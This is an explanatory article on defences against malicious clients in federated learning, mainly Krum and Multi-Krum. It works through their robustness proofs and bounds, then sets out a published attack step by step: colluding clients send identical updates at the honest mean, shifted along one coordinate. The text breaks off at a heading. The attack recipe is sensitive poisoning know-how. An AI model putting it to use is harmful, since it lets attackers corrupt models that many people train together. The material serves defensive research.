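# Why Krum and other distance-based defences in federated learning can select a malicious update

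## How a server filters client updates by length and by distance

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners, such as the text on people's phones or the records of separate hospitals. A central server holds the model. The participants, or clients, train on their own data and send the server only their proposed changes to the model, which the server combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind.

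Federated learning keeps raw data private, but it also prevents the server from checking how a client computed its update. Some clients may be faulty or controlled by someone who wants the model to fail. These clients are often called Byzantine, a term from fault-tolerant computing for components that may behave in any way. Krum, one of the earliest and most studied defences, selects the update closest to its neighbours, on the assumption that honest updates are roughly similar and malicious ones are different. An attacker who knows this can send a harmful update that is close to the honest ones.

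### One round of training

Here, a model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is a vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step against the gradient. It stops where the gradient is zero, which is called a stationary point. A local minimum is a point where no nearby setting of the parameters gives a lower loss, although a distant one may. Finding the lowest possible loss is intractable in general for neural networks, so Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, require a robust method only to reach a stationary point of the honest clients' average loss, or come near one.

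In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, a round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client computes an update from its own data. In the simplest version, the update is the gradient of the loss on all the client's data. In federated averaging, the version they recommend, the client takes many gradient steps and returns the resulting parameters. The server then combines the updates into one using an aggregation rule, usually an average weighted by how much data each client has. The server uses the result to change the model, and the next round starts. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the problems of a real system, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

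An update is a vector with d coordinates. Its length, or Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. The spread of the honest updates is their root-mean-square distance from their mean. If every coordinate varies with standard deviation s, the spread is s√d, which becomes large in large models even when s is tiny. For example, if s = 0.01, the honest updates to an image classifier with 431,080 parameters, which is small by current standards, have a spread of about 6.6.

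Honest updates differ for two reasons. Each client may compute its gradient from a limited sample, which adds noise that larger samples reduce. Clients also hold different data, since one person's phone does not represent the population, and taking more samples from that phone does not remove the difference. Allouah and colleagues measure this difference, called heterogeneity, by the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. Heterogeneity matters to any filter because honest updates can diverge so much that a robust rule discards them as outliers, as González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) note in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such defences.

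### Why the server cannot simply average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot withstand a single malicious client, and their proof takes one line. Suppose the server outputs a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the n updates, with no weight equal to zero. Client n wants the output to be some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

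and when the server adds everything up, the honest terms cancel and U remains. Changing the weights does not help unless the server sets the attacker's weight to zero, for which it would have to know who the attacker is.

Suppose a model has one parameter and five honest clients send updates of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7, which have a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A sixth client can bring the average of all six updates to −5 by sending −35.2. The formula assumes that the attacker knows the other updates exactly, but a guess works nearly as well because, with equal weights, an error in the guessed sum of the other updates shifts the average by only 1/n of that error.

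### Filters that look at length

The value −35.2 stands out among numbers near 1, so the obvious countermeasure is to look for updates of unusual size. The term "norm-based" causes some confusion because it covers two kinds of filter that behave quite differently. One measures the norm of each update by itself, while the other measures the distance between two updates, which is the norm of their difference.

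Clipping is a length-based filter. The server chooses a threshold C and multiplies every update x by min(1, C/‖x‖), which shrinks longer updates to length C without changing their direction and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The threshold can be constant or depend on the updates that arrive. Allouah and colleagues propose an adaptive version that shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n−f) rounded down and f is the number of malicious clients the server is meant to withstand. With n = 7 clients and f = 2, the server would shorten the two longest updates.

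A server can also discard long updates. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, compared discarding the f longest gradients with a milder variant that scales them down to the length of the longest remaining gradient. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning*, extended the first method to noisy gradients and neural networks. In this method, called comparative gradient elimination, the server sorts the n updates by norm, drops the f longest and adds up the rest, with no threshold to tune. At most f clients are malicious, so if a malicious update survives, at least one of the dropped updates must be honest, and the surviving update can be no longer than that one.

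Gupta and colleagues prove that comparative gradient elimination brings training near the minimum when the fraction f/n is below λ/(2λ+μ), where λ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves and μ is an upper bound. Since μ is never smaller than λ, this limit is at most one third. The proof also requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have. In an experiment, they trained the 431,080-parameter classifier of handwritten digits on 40 simulated clients, 8 of which either reversed their gradients or trained on wrong labels. The method did about as well as Multi-Krum, described below, and took 0.57 seconds per round against 2.2. The result is informative about speed and crude sabotage, but much less so about a careful attacker, because neither fault was designed to exploit a filter.

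A length filter ignores direction, so attackers can cancel the honest clients' progress with updates of ordinary length. If two malicious clients join the five honest ones from the example and both send −1.2, the two longest updates are the honest 1.7 and 1.3. The server drops those two, and the remaining five average −0.04.

### Krum

A distance filter catches that particular attack, since −1.2 lies far from every honest value, but its success against other attacks depends on how the server combines the distances. A natural rule is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one malicious client but fails against two. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean of all the updates, so the rule picks the update nearest that mean. One attacker can send a distant value to move the mean away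 from the honest updates, and the other can then send the resulting mean.

In the running example, suppose one malicious client sends 100 and the other sends 17.53, which is then the mean of all seven values. The update at 17.53 has a sum of squared distances of about 8,160. The best honest client, at 1.7, has a sum of about 9,920, so the server selects 17.53. The update at 100 has no chance of being selected, but it causes this result because every candidate's sum includes the distance to it.

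Krum removes that lever by leaving distant updates out of the sum. (Its inventors named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.) The server has to settle on a value of f in advance. In each round it then does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n−f−2 other updates that lie nearest and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score.
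3. It takes the update with the lowest score, unaltered, as the aggregate for the round.

Suppose the two malicious clients now send 10 and −10. With n = 7 and f = 2, Krum scores each update using its n − f − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 | 1.33 |
| **0.8** | 1.0, 0.4, 1.3 | **0.45** |
| 1.0 | 0.8, 1.3, 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 1.3 | 1.0, 1.7, 0.8 | 0.50 |
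| 1.7 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.7, 1.3, 1.0 | 226 |
| −10 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 346 |

Krum picks 0.8. Both attackers score far too high to be selected, and the pair 100 and 17.53 would also fail, because 17.53 now scores about 790. The honest value nearest the honest mean of 1.04 is 1.0, which narrowly loses to 0.8. This can happen because Krum favours updates with close neighbours and doesn't use the mean of the honest updates.

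Papers differ by one in how many neighbours they count. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses the n−f nearest points including the update itself, so it counts n−f−1 neighbours instead of n−f−2. This hardly matters with thousands of clients, but in the example, adding a fourth neighbour changes the selected update from 0.8 to 1.0.

Krum's formal guarantee requires n ≥ 2f+3 clients and a limit on the noise in honest updates. With that many clients, every score includes at least f+1 neighbours. At most f−1 of a malicious update's neighbours can be other malicious updates, so it must also lie reasonably near some honest updates to get a low score. With n = 2f+1, each score would include only f−1 neighbours, and f identical malicious updates would all score zero.

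The server can run Krum even when its guarantee doesn't hold, because the algorithm needs only one neighbour to count (n−f−2 ≥ 1). *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) distinguishes these two conditions. Its experiments use four clients with f = 1, which is enough to compute Krum, but the theorem requires five. They include a test with two coordinated attackers, which the paper presents as a stress test outside the theory. With four clients and f = 1, each score is a single distance, so two attackers that send the same vector both score zero.

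Operators can easily stray outside the conditions without noticing when they use existing software. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), part of a widely available framework for federated learning, keeps the number of neighbours at one or more, whatever n and f are. It also sets the number of malicious clients to zero by default. An operator who keeps that default gets a version of Krum that ignores only the farthest update, which is close to the rule that two colluding clients can defeat.

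The same code compares the clients' full parameter vectors instead of their changes to the model. This does not affect Krum's selection, because all clients start the round from the same parameters, and adding the same vector to every update leaves the distances between them unchanged. It can change their lengths, however, so a server must subtract the old model's parameters before it filters or clips by length.

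Selecting one update wastes the work of all the other clients. Multi-Krum therefore averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 averages 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 to give 1.03, and m = 5 gives exactly the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed running Krum, removing the winner and repeating until m updates had been chosen. They also mentioned scoring once and taking the m lowest-scoring updates, which needs less computation, but had not proved that this method was resilient. Flower Labs implements this second method, and Bareilles and colleagues analyse it. They report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and that it is more robust and trains faster in published comparisons, including those in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the original paper.

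### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of getting past either kind of filter depends on what the attacker can see. Theoretical work assumes the worst case. Blanchard and colleagues let malicious clients collude and see the aggregation rule and every honest update before choosing their own. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) also lets the attacker know all the clients' data and the server's random numbers, and take over a different set of machines in each round. A guarantee that holds against such an omniscient attacker also holds against any weaker one.

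Gupta and Vaidya simulated an ignorant attacker and an omniscient one in a small regression problem with six clients, one of them malicious. The ignorant attacker sent random vectors. The omniscient attacker knew the correct answer and pushed the model directly away from it, using a vector as long as the second-longest honest gradient so that the filter would discard an honest client instead. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the server's aggregation rule in mind. Training with the length filter converged in both cases, as Gupta and Vaidya's theorem for noiseless data predicts.

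An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and updates of the clients it controls. Because those clients hold genuine data, the attacker can compute the updates they would have sent honestly and treat them as a sample of everyone else's. The attack on Krum in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) does this when it cannot observe the honest clients, searching for a harmful update that Krum would select over the controlled clients' honest updates. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) uses a similar approach and relies on the assumption, common in proofs of robustness, that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The more the clients' data differ, the less the attacker can learn about the other clients from the few it controls.

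Knowing the aggregation rule is different from knowing the honest updates, and papers do not always distinguish the two. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021), even the attacker with partial knowledge knows which rule the server uses. *XFED* (2026) defines partial knowledge only by access to the malicious clients, and treats ignorance of the server's mechanisms as one reason such attacks are difficult.

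## The case for Krum: a selected malicious update stays near the honest ones

Krum's inventors, Blanchard and colleagues, expected the rule to sometimes select a malicious update, and they call this case the "core difficulty" of their proof. They show that Krum selects an update only if it lies near honest ones, which limits the harm when the server uses it. They compare this to the median. If honest participants supply most of the numbers in a list, the median lies between two of their numbers even when an attacker supplied it.

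In the running example, the five honest clients send 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7. Suppose the two malicious clients both send 0.5. The three updates nearest to each malicious one are its copy, 0.4 and 0.8, which give it a score of 0.10. The lowest honest score is 0.18, so Krum selects 0.5. This malicious update still moves the model in the right direction, by about half the honest mean of 1.04.

### Why a low score keeps an update close

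The proof compares the selected malicious update, B, with any honest update, V.

1. B won, so its score is no higher than V's.
2. At least n−2f−2 of the neighbours in B's score are honest. The squared distances from B to these neighbours add up to no more than B's score, and so to no more than V's. If V's score is low, B must lie close to the average of its honest neighbours.
3. V's score may itself include distances to malicious updates. However, Krum leaves f+1 of the other updates out of that score, and at most f clients are malicious, so at least one of the omitted updates is honest. It lies at least as far from V as any neighbour that Krum counted. Every malicious distance in V's score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest updates.

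In the example, take V = 0.8. Its three nearest neighbours are 1.0 and the two copies of 0.5, and Krum leaves out 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7. The copies are 0.3 away from V, and the nearest omitted honest update is 0.4 away.

After the third step, the bound contains only distances between honest updates. The attacker can choose where to put B, but how much the honest updates differ from each other determines how far B can be from them and still be selected.

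Blanchard and colleagues then turn this into a statement about the true gradient, g. They assume that all honest clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, so that every honest update equals g plus random noise. They write σ for the standard deviation of a typical coordinate, which makes √d·σ the spread of the honest updates. Their result is that Krum's average output lies within η(n,f)·√d·σ of g, where

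η(n,f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1) ] / (n−2f−2) ) ).

The average is over the honest clients' random samples. It does not assume an average attacker, who may still choose the worst possible vectors.

### How strong the signal has to be

A bound on distance is useful only if it is small compared with the gradient itself. Blanchard and colleagues express this through a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is an angle below 90 degrees. An aggregation rule with output F has the property if, whatever f malicious clients send, two conditions hold:

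- The average output satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. On average, then, the server moves the model in a direction that lowers the loss.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖ʳ stays below a combination of the corresponding averages for honest updates. This prevents rare, enormous outputs from undoing the progress of many ordinary rounds.

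Krum has this property when n > 2f+2 and

η(n,f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖.

The angle then satisfies sin α = η(n,f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. Krum's average output lies in a ball around g. If the ball's radius is smaller than the length of g, it does not contain the origin, and every vector in it points less than 90 degrees away from g.

The condition is hard to meet. With n = 39 clients, f = 9 of them malicious, the fraction in the formula is (252 + 2,349)/19 ≈ 136.9, which gives η ≈ 18, so the true gradient must be more than 18 times as long as the spread of the honest updates. With n = 57 and f = 27, there are still 30 honest clients, but the denominator n−2f−2 falls from 19 to 1 and η rises to about 209. For the digit classifier with its spread of 6.6, the gradient would have to be longer than about 120 in the first case and about 1,370 in the second.

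Honest clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, as Blanchard and colleagues suggest, but the spread falls only with the square root of the number of examples. If the gradient is initially as long as the spread, each client needs about 330 times as many examples per round to meet the condition with 9 malicious clients, and about 44,000 times as many with 27.

These figures overstate what Krum needs. Setting f = 0 in the formula gives η = √(2n), or 8.8 for 39 clients, so the proof requires a strong signal even when nobody is attacking. The bound is loose because the proof adds up the bounds for all the clients that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one, and replaces the distance to one far-off honest update with the sum of the distances to all honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues did not settle whether a smaller factor would be enough. The condition is also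 sufficient but not necessary. The running example violates it, since η(7,2) ≈ 7.3 would require a gradient of about 3.2 and the honest mean is 1.04, yet Krum still handled the attack with 10 and −10.

### Why the condition fails late in training

Even with a better constant, η(n,f)·√d·σ would eventually exceed ‖g‖ during successful training. The gradient approaches zero, but the noise in the honest updates usually does not, because individual examples still have gradients that point in different directions. Larger samples only postpone the problem, since each time the gradient halves, the clients need four times as many examples to halve the noise.

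Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient tends to zero, but their theorem assumes that the noise condition holds at every point. They therefore tell readers to interpret it as a weaker claim, that training reaches a basin where ‖g‖ ≤ η(n,f)·√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". They write that malicious clients may exploit the noise inside this basin to bias the server's choice.

Privacy protection makes the problem worse. Under differential privacy, as commonly implemented, each honest client adds random noise to its update so that nobody can infer much about any single training example. This noise stays the same size however small the gradient becomes. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proved that no aggregation rule can then satisfy a condition of this type at every point. The proof of robustness therefore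 no longer applies, although a rule may still be robust. The paper also showed that if the condition holds wherever the gradient exceeds a chosen threshold, training brings the gradient down to about that threshold. The threshold has to rise with the number of parameters and can fall with larger batches. A version of the 2017 argument therefore still works under persistent noise, but training stops farther from a stationary point.

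### A bound that holds in every round

Later work separates what the aggregation rule does from what the gradient happens to be. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S containing n−f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The right-hand side is κ times the squared spread of S. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every set that could be the honest one. It needs no assumption about noise, shared data or the length of the gradient, and it applies to each round separately.

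Their proof for Krum uses the 2017 idea but is shorter. Their version of Krum counts one more neighbour and works whenever n > 2f. On average, an honest update's n−f nearest points, counting itself, are at least as close to it as the n−f honest updates are. The average honest score is therefore at most 2(n−f) times the squared spread, and the winner's score is no higher than that average. The winner's neighbourhood and the honest set each contain n−f of the n updates, so they share at least n−2f. These shared updates bound the winner's distance from the honest mean, and the arithmetic gives κ = 6(n−f)/(n−2f).

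That formula assumes that the server knows f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends it to a server that assumes a higher number, f̂, and gives a bound of 6(n−f)/(n−f−f̂). With 39 clients and 9 attackers, a server that assumes 15 attackers raises its bound moderately, from 8.6 to 12.

Bareilles and colleagues tightened these results in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also robust for every larger κ, so a published value may reflect a loose proof more than a weak rule. They therefore define the robustness coefficient, κ*, as the smallest κ that works, which equals the worst-case ratio of squared error to squared spread. Calculating κ* exactly is hard, so they derive upper and lower bounds for it. For Krum, they lower the constant in the upper bound from 6 to (1+√2)² ≈ 5.83.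 In the example with two copies of 0.5, the squared error is 1.5 times the squared spread, well under the upper bound of 9.7 for n = 7 and f = 2.

They also describe their work as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first to give a bound in terms of the spread, but two earlier papers gave other guarantees. In 2019, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues published a proof in *AGGREGATHOR* that Multi-Krum has (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for any m up to n−f−2, provided that a noise condition like Krum's holds. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) then gave a worst-case guarantee for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum with f < n/2, which limits the error to a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. That distance can be much greater than the spread. For example, if 28 of 30 honest clients send identical updates and the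 other two send outliers on opposite sides of them, those two can be 7.7 spreads apart. The 2026 bound does not depend on the two most extreme honest clients in this way.

### How far the output can be from the honest mean

For n = 39 and f = 9, Krum's upper bound is 5.83 × 30/21 ≈ 8.3. Multi-Krum has its lowest upper bound when it averages m = n−f updates, where the formula is

(n−f)/(n−2f) · ( √((n−2f)/(n−f)) + √(2f/(n−f)) + f/(n−f) )²,

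or about 5.2 here. These numbers describe squared errors, so their square roots give distances.

| Rule (n = 39, f = 9) | Robustness coefficient | Worst-case distance from the honest mean, in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | between 1.7 and 8.3 | between 1.3 and 2.9 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 30 | between 1.7 and 5.2 | between 1.3 and 2.3 |
| Any rule | at least 0.43 | at least 0.65 |

An attacker therefore cannot make Krum return a vector more than 2.9 spreads from the honest mean, whatever its clients send. A randomly chosen honest update is already one spread from that mean in root-mean-square distance, so a good part of Krum's error comes from using a single update instead of an average.

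The new bound also relaxes the old noise condition. Under the 2017 assumptions the honest mean equals g on average, so Krum's average output lies within √κ* spreads of g. With 9 attackers, the gradient then has to exceed 2.9 spreads instead of 18, and with 27 attackers, 7.6 instead of 209. This result applies to the version of Krum with a slightly different neighbour count, but it largely answers the question Blanchard and colleagues left open by showing that most of their large factor came from the proof.

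The last row of the table comes from an ambiguity that no rule can resolve. Suppose 30 clients send 0 and 9 send 1. If the 30 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the server would receive the same updates if the 9 clients sending 1 were honest, along with 21 of those sending 0, and the other 9 were malicious. The honest mean would then be 0.3 and the spread 0.46, so returning 0 would be wrong by 0.65 spreads. In general, this argument gives a lower bound of f/(n−2f) on κ*.

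Krum's own lower bound needs a similar construction with only two points. Bareilles and colleagues place 19 updates at 1 and 20 at 0. The honest clients sent all 19 ones and 11 of the zeros, and the malicious clients sent the other 9 zeros. Each score covers the 30 nearest points, including the update itself:

- An update at 0 has 20 points at distance zero and 10 at distance one, for a total of 10.
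- An update at 1 has 19 points at distance zero and 11 at distance one, for a total of 11.

Krum returns 0. The honest mean is 19/30 ≈ 0.63 and the squared spread is (19/30)(11/30) ≈ 0.23, so the squared error of 0.40 is about 1.7 times the squared spread. For odd n, the same steps give a ratio of (n−1)/(n−2f+1). The attackers only had to copy the smaller honest group's update to make that group look like the larger one.

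Krum's coefficient does not shrink when attackers are rare, as a related example from Allouah and colleagues shows. They split the honest clients evenly between −1 and 1 and let the malicious clients send 1. Even among thousands of clients, a single malicious one is enough to make Krum return 1, which is one standard deviation from the honest mean of 0. With one malicious client, the general floor f/(n−2f) tends to zero as the number of clients grows. Krum's coefficient does not, because Krum has to return one of the updates it received and none of them lies at the mean.

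Multi-Krum can avoid that problem by averaging, but it has its own weakness. If 9 honest clients send −1, 21 send 0 and 9 malicious clients send a value just below 1, Multi-Krum with m = 30 keeps the malicious updates and discards the honest ones at −1, which are slightly farther from the centre. Its output is almost 0.3, which is 1.3 spreads from the honest mean of −0.3.

The ranges for the two rules overlap, so these bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case. Its upper bound is no better than Krum's when m is small; with 39 clients and 9 attackers, the improvement begins at m = 21. The stronger argument for Multi-Krum is that it uses more of the honest clients' work with no proven loss of robustness. Damaskinos and colleagues calculate that, without any attack, Multi-Krum trains at roughly √(m/n) times the speed of plain averaging, or about 85% for m = 28 and n = 39.

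### From one round to a trained model

A bound on each round leads to a bound on the whole of training. Allouah and colleagues consider clients that compute exact gradients on all their data, so that honest updates differ only through heterogeneity. Let G² be an upper limit on that heterogeneity, measured as a squared distance. After T rounds, with a suitable step size, the server can pick out a model at which the gradient of the honest clients' average loss satisfies

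‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·Δ/T,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears with more training. The first remains, and for n = 39 and f = 9 it allows a gradient of up to 5.8G with Krum and 4.6G with Multi-Krum.

This improves on the "almost flat" basin of 2017, because sampling noise need not leave a permanent error. In a second theorem, Allouah and colleagues let honest clients compute gradients on random samples and send a running average of the recent ones. The noise's contribution to the average squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but a multiple of κG² remains. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G² for all sets of clients with heterogeneity G, so some error of this kind is unavoidable. Krum's error is larger than this limit when attackers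 are few, because its κ does not fall with f/n. Allouah and colleagues propose to close the gap by averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before the server applies the rule.

When fewer than half the clients are malicious, Krum keeps every aggregate close to the mean of the honest updates, within a known multiple of their spread, and training reaches a region where the honest clients' gradient is small. Both bounds loosen as honest clients disagree more, so even though the proof is correct, the guarantee is weak when clients have very different data.

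Neither limit concerns the model's accuracy. A gradient can be small at a good minimum, at a poor one or on a plateau, and any of these satisfies the theorems. Damaskinos and colleagues, who include two of Krum's inventors, call this guarantee weak Byzantine resilience and warn that an attacker may steer training to a stationary point with poor accuracy. They call a rule "strong" only if it also keeps each coordinate of the output close to an honest value, because a limit on total distance lets an attacker concentrate all the permitted deviation in a single parameter.

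## The case against Krum: a harmful update fits within the distance it accepts

The warning about a single parameter goes back to an attack that three of the same researchers published a year earlier. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue that Krum's proof, which they do not dispute, allows an enormous deviation in a single parameter when the model has many.

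### Two disagreements with the same distance

Euclidean distance depends only on the sum of the squared differences across all coordinates. If two updates differ by 0.1 on each of 10,000 coordinates, the distance between them is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. The distance is also 10 if they agree on 9,999 coordinates and differ by 10 on the last one.

Honest clients normally disagree by small amounts across all the parameters. Gradient descent copes well with such errors, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that they can even help training to leave a poor local minimum. But a disagreement of 10 on one coordinate is a hundred times larger than anything the honest clients propose for that parameter. Krum uses only distances, so it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. *Cronus* (2019) notes that Krum filters whole vectors but not outlying coordinates.

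The more parameters a model has, the further an attacker can move a single one within the distance Krum accepts. Damaskinos and colleagues explain this with a cube whose sides have length 1 and whose diagonal has length √d in d dimensions. Two honest updates that differ by 1 on every coordinate are √d apart, so an attacker can change one coordinate of an honest update by √d and stay within the same distance. With 80,000 parameters, that change is about 283 times the difference between the honest updates on that coordinate.

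Changing the distance measure does not remove the problem. If the server adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, the factor rises from √d to d. The infinity norm, which is the largest difference on any one coordinate, leaves no extra room on a single coordinate, but it does not count smaller differences on the others. Honest updates already differ a good deal on the coordinate where they differ most, so an attacker can shift all the others by a smaller amount and barely affect the distance.

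### How the attack works

In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It waits for the n−f honest updates, reads them and computes their mean, V̄.
2. It chooses one coordinate and forms B(γ) = V̄ + γE, where E is 1 on that coordinate and 0 on all the others.
3. It estimates the largest γ for which the server's rule would still select B(γ). El Mhamdi and colleagues do this with a simple linear regression.
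4. All f malicious clients send this same vector.

When Krum selects B(γ), all the harm comes from one coordinate of the update. The other d−1 parameters receive a better update than usual, because the honest mean is less noisy than any single honest update. If the server uses the infinity norm, the attacker follows the same steps but sets every coordinate of E to 1.

El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that with n = 2f+3 clients, the fewest Krum's guarantee allows, the largest acceptable γ is of order √f·√d times the typical difference between two honest updates on one coordinate. They attribute the factor √f to the malicious clients sending identical vectors, which lowers the vectors' scores.

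### How far the update can move

That estimate gives an order of magnitude for one combination of n and f. A short calculation, which does not appear in the 2018 paper, gives the limit for any combination. Suppose that the noise in honest updates is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation s on each, and that d is large enough for all honest pairs to be about equally far apart. Let Δ be the deviation, the difference between the malicious update and the honest mean. The squared distances are then roughly:

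- 2ds² between two honest updates, since both contain noise;
- ds² + ‖Δ‖² between a malicious update and an honest one, since the mean contains hardly any noise;
- 0 between two malicious updates.

Of the n−f−2 neighbours that count towards a malicious update's score, f−1 are copies of itself and the remaining n−2f−1 are honest, so the score is

(n−2f−1)(ds² + ‖Δ‖²).

If ‖Δ‖ is larger than s√d, an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is

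(n−f−2)·2ds².

Krum selects the malicious update when its score is the lower of the two. Rearranging gives

‖Δ‖ < s√d · √( (n−3)/(n−2f−1) ).

Krum also selects malicious updates that deviate by less than s√d, the spread of the honest updates, although the honest scores then include some distances to malicious updates. With n = 2f+3, the limit becomes s√(fd), or √f times the spread, which agrees with the published estimate.

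| Clients | Malicious | Limit in spreads | Limit on one coordinate, d = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 1.0 | 283s |
| 39 | 9 | 1.3 | 379s |
| 39 | 18 | 4.2 | 1,200s |
| 57 | 27 | 5.2 | 1,470s |

*A Little Is Enough* points out that when there are very many parameters, even the best honest update has a few far from the mean. If the noise is normally distributed, an honest update with 80,000 coordinates has about 216 more than 3s from the mean, and its most extreme coordinate lies at 4s or 5s, far less than 379s.

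With many clients, the limit depends only on the malicious share β, so recruiting more does not shrink it. It approaches 1/√(1−2β) spreads, which is 1.1 when 10% of clients are malicious, 1.4 at 25% and 2.2 at 40%. Multi-Krum weakens the attack by averaging the malicious updates with honest ones, although it still selects every malicious copy because they all have the same low score. If the server averages 28 of 39 updates and 9 of the 28 are malicious, the coordinate moves by up to 122s instead of 379s.

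The attack is consistent with Krum's guarantee. With 9 malicious clients out of 39, an update at the limit has a squared error of 1.8 times the squared spread, and Bareilles and colleagues place the worst case between 1.7 and 8.3 times. With 27 out of 57, the squared error at the limit is 27 times the squared spread, and their bounds are 14 and 58. Their version of Krum counts one more neighbour, which lowers the 27 to about 18. This is still above their lower bound of 14, which comes from an example that places all the updates at two points. A deviation from the honest mean therefore does more damage than their example when attackers are numerous.

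*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that can be used to check the formula, though it was designed for another purpose. In it, 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, trained an image classifier, and the server used Multi-Krum. The malicious clients sent the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations on every coordinate, which is a deviation of z spreads. The formula depends only on the length of the deviation, so it should apply here, and it predicts a limit of √(22/14) ≈ 1.25 spreads. Multi-Krum kept every malicious update when z was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and none when z was 1.5.

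The formula is less reliable when a few coordinates contain most of the noise or when clients hold very different data. Distances between honest clients then vary widely, and one honest client may score lower than an attacker who relied on the average distance. That attacker would need a smaller deviation or would succeed only in some rounds.

### Why the malicious update has the lowest score

Part of the attacker's advantage comes from starting at the mean. Two honest updates are √2 times as far from each other as either is from the honest mean, because the distance between them includes noise from both. An update at the mean is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, by ds² in squared distance, and the attacker can use all of this margin to change one coordinate. A single malicious client can do this alone, which is why the limit for f = 1 is exactly s√d.

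*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) illustrates this in three dimensions. Two honest vectors lie in a plane and point in different directions. The malicious vector is midway between them within the plane, but it also rises out of the plane, towards a poor minimum. Because it is central within the plane, it can rise considerably and still be within the distance Krum accepts. In a large model, honest clients disagree a little in very many directions, so an attacker whose update is central in all of them can deviate a lot in the one direction that matters to the attack.

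The rest of the advantage comes from the copies. With 57 clients, of which 27 are malicious, Krum adds up 28 squared distances for each update. A malicious update has 26 copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. An honest update scores 28 × 2ds² = 56ds², and the malicious update matches that if its squared distance to each of the two honest neighbours is 28ds². An update at the mean would already have a squared distance of ds² to each, which leaves 27ds² for the squared deviation. With 9 malicious clients out of 39, only 8 of the 28 distances are zero, so the copies add much less.

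*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes a different attack that also relies on copies, in which malicious clients degrade the model with excessive privacy noise. If each malicious client drew its own noise, its update would be far from every other update, including those of the other malicious clients. So they all send the same noisy update, and adjust the noise until that update is about as far from the honest updates as those are from each other.

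Rejecting exact duplicates would achieve little. In the 57-client case, each attacker could add its own random noise of 0.1s to every coordinate, and this would raise its score by only about 1% of the honest score it has to stay below.

### Why a length filter passes it as well

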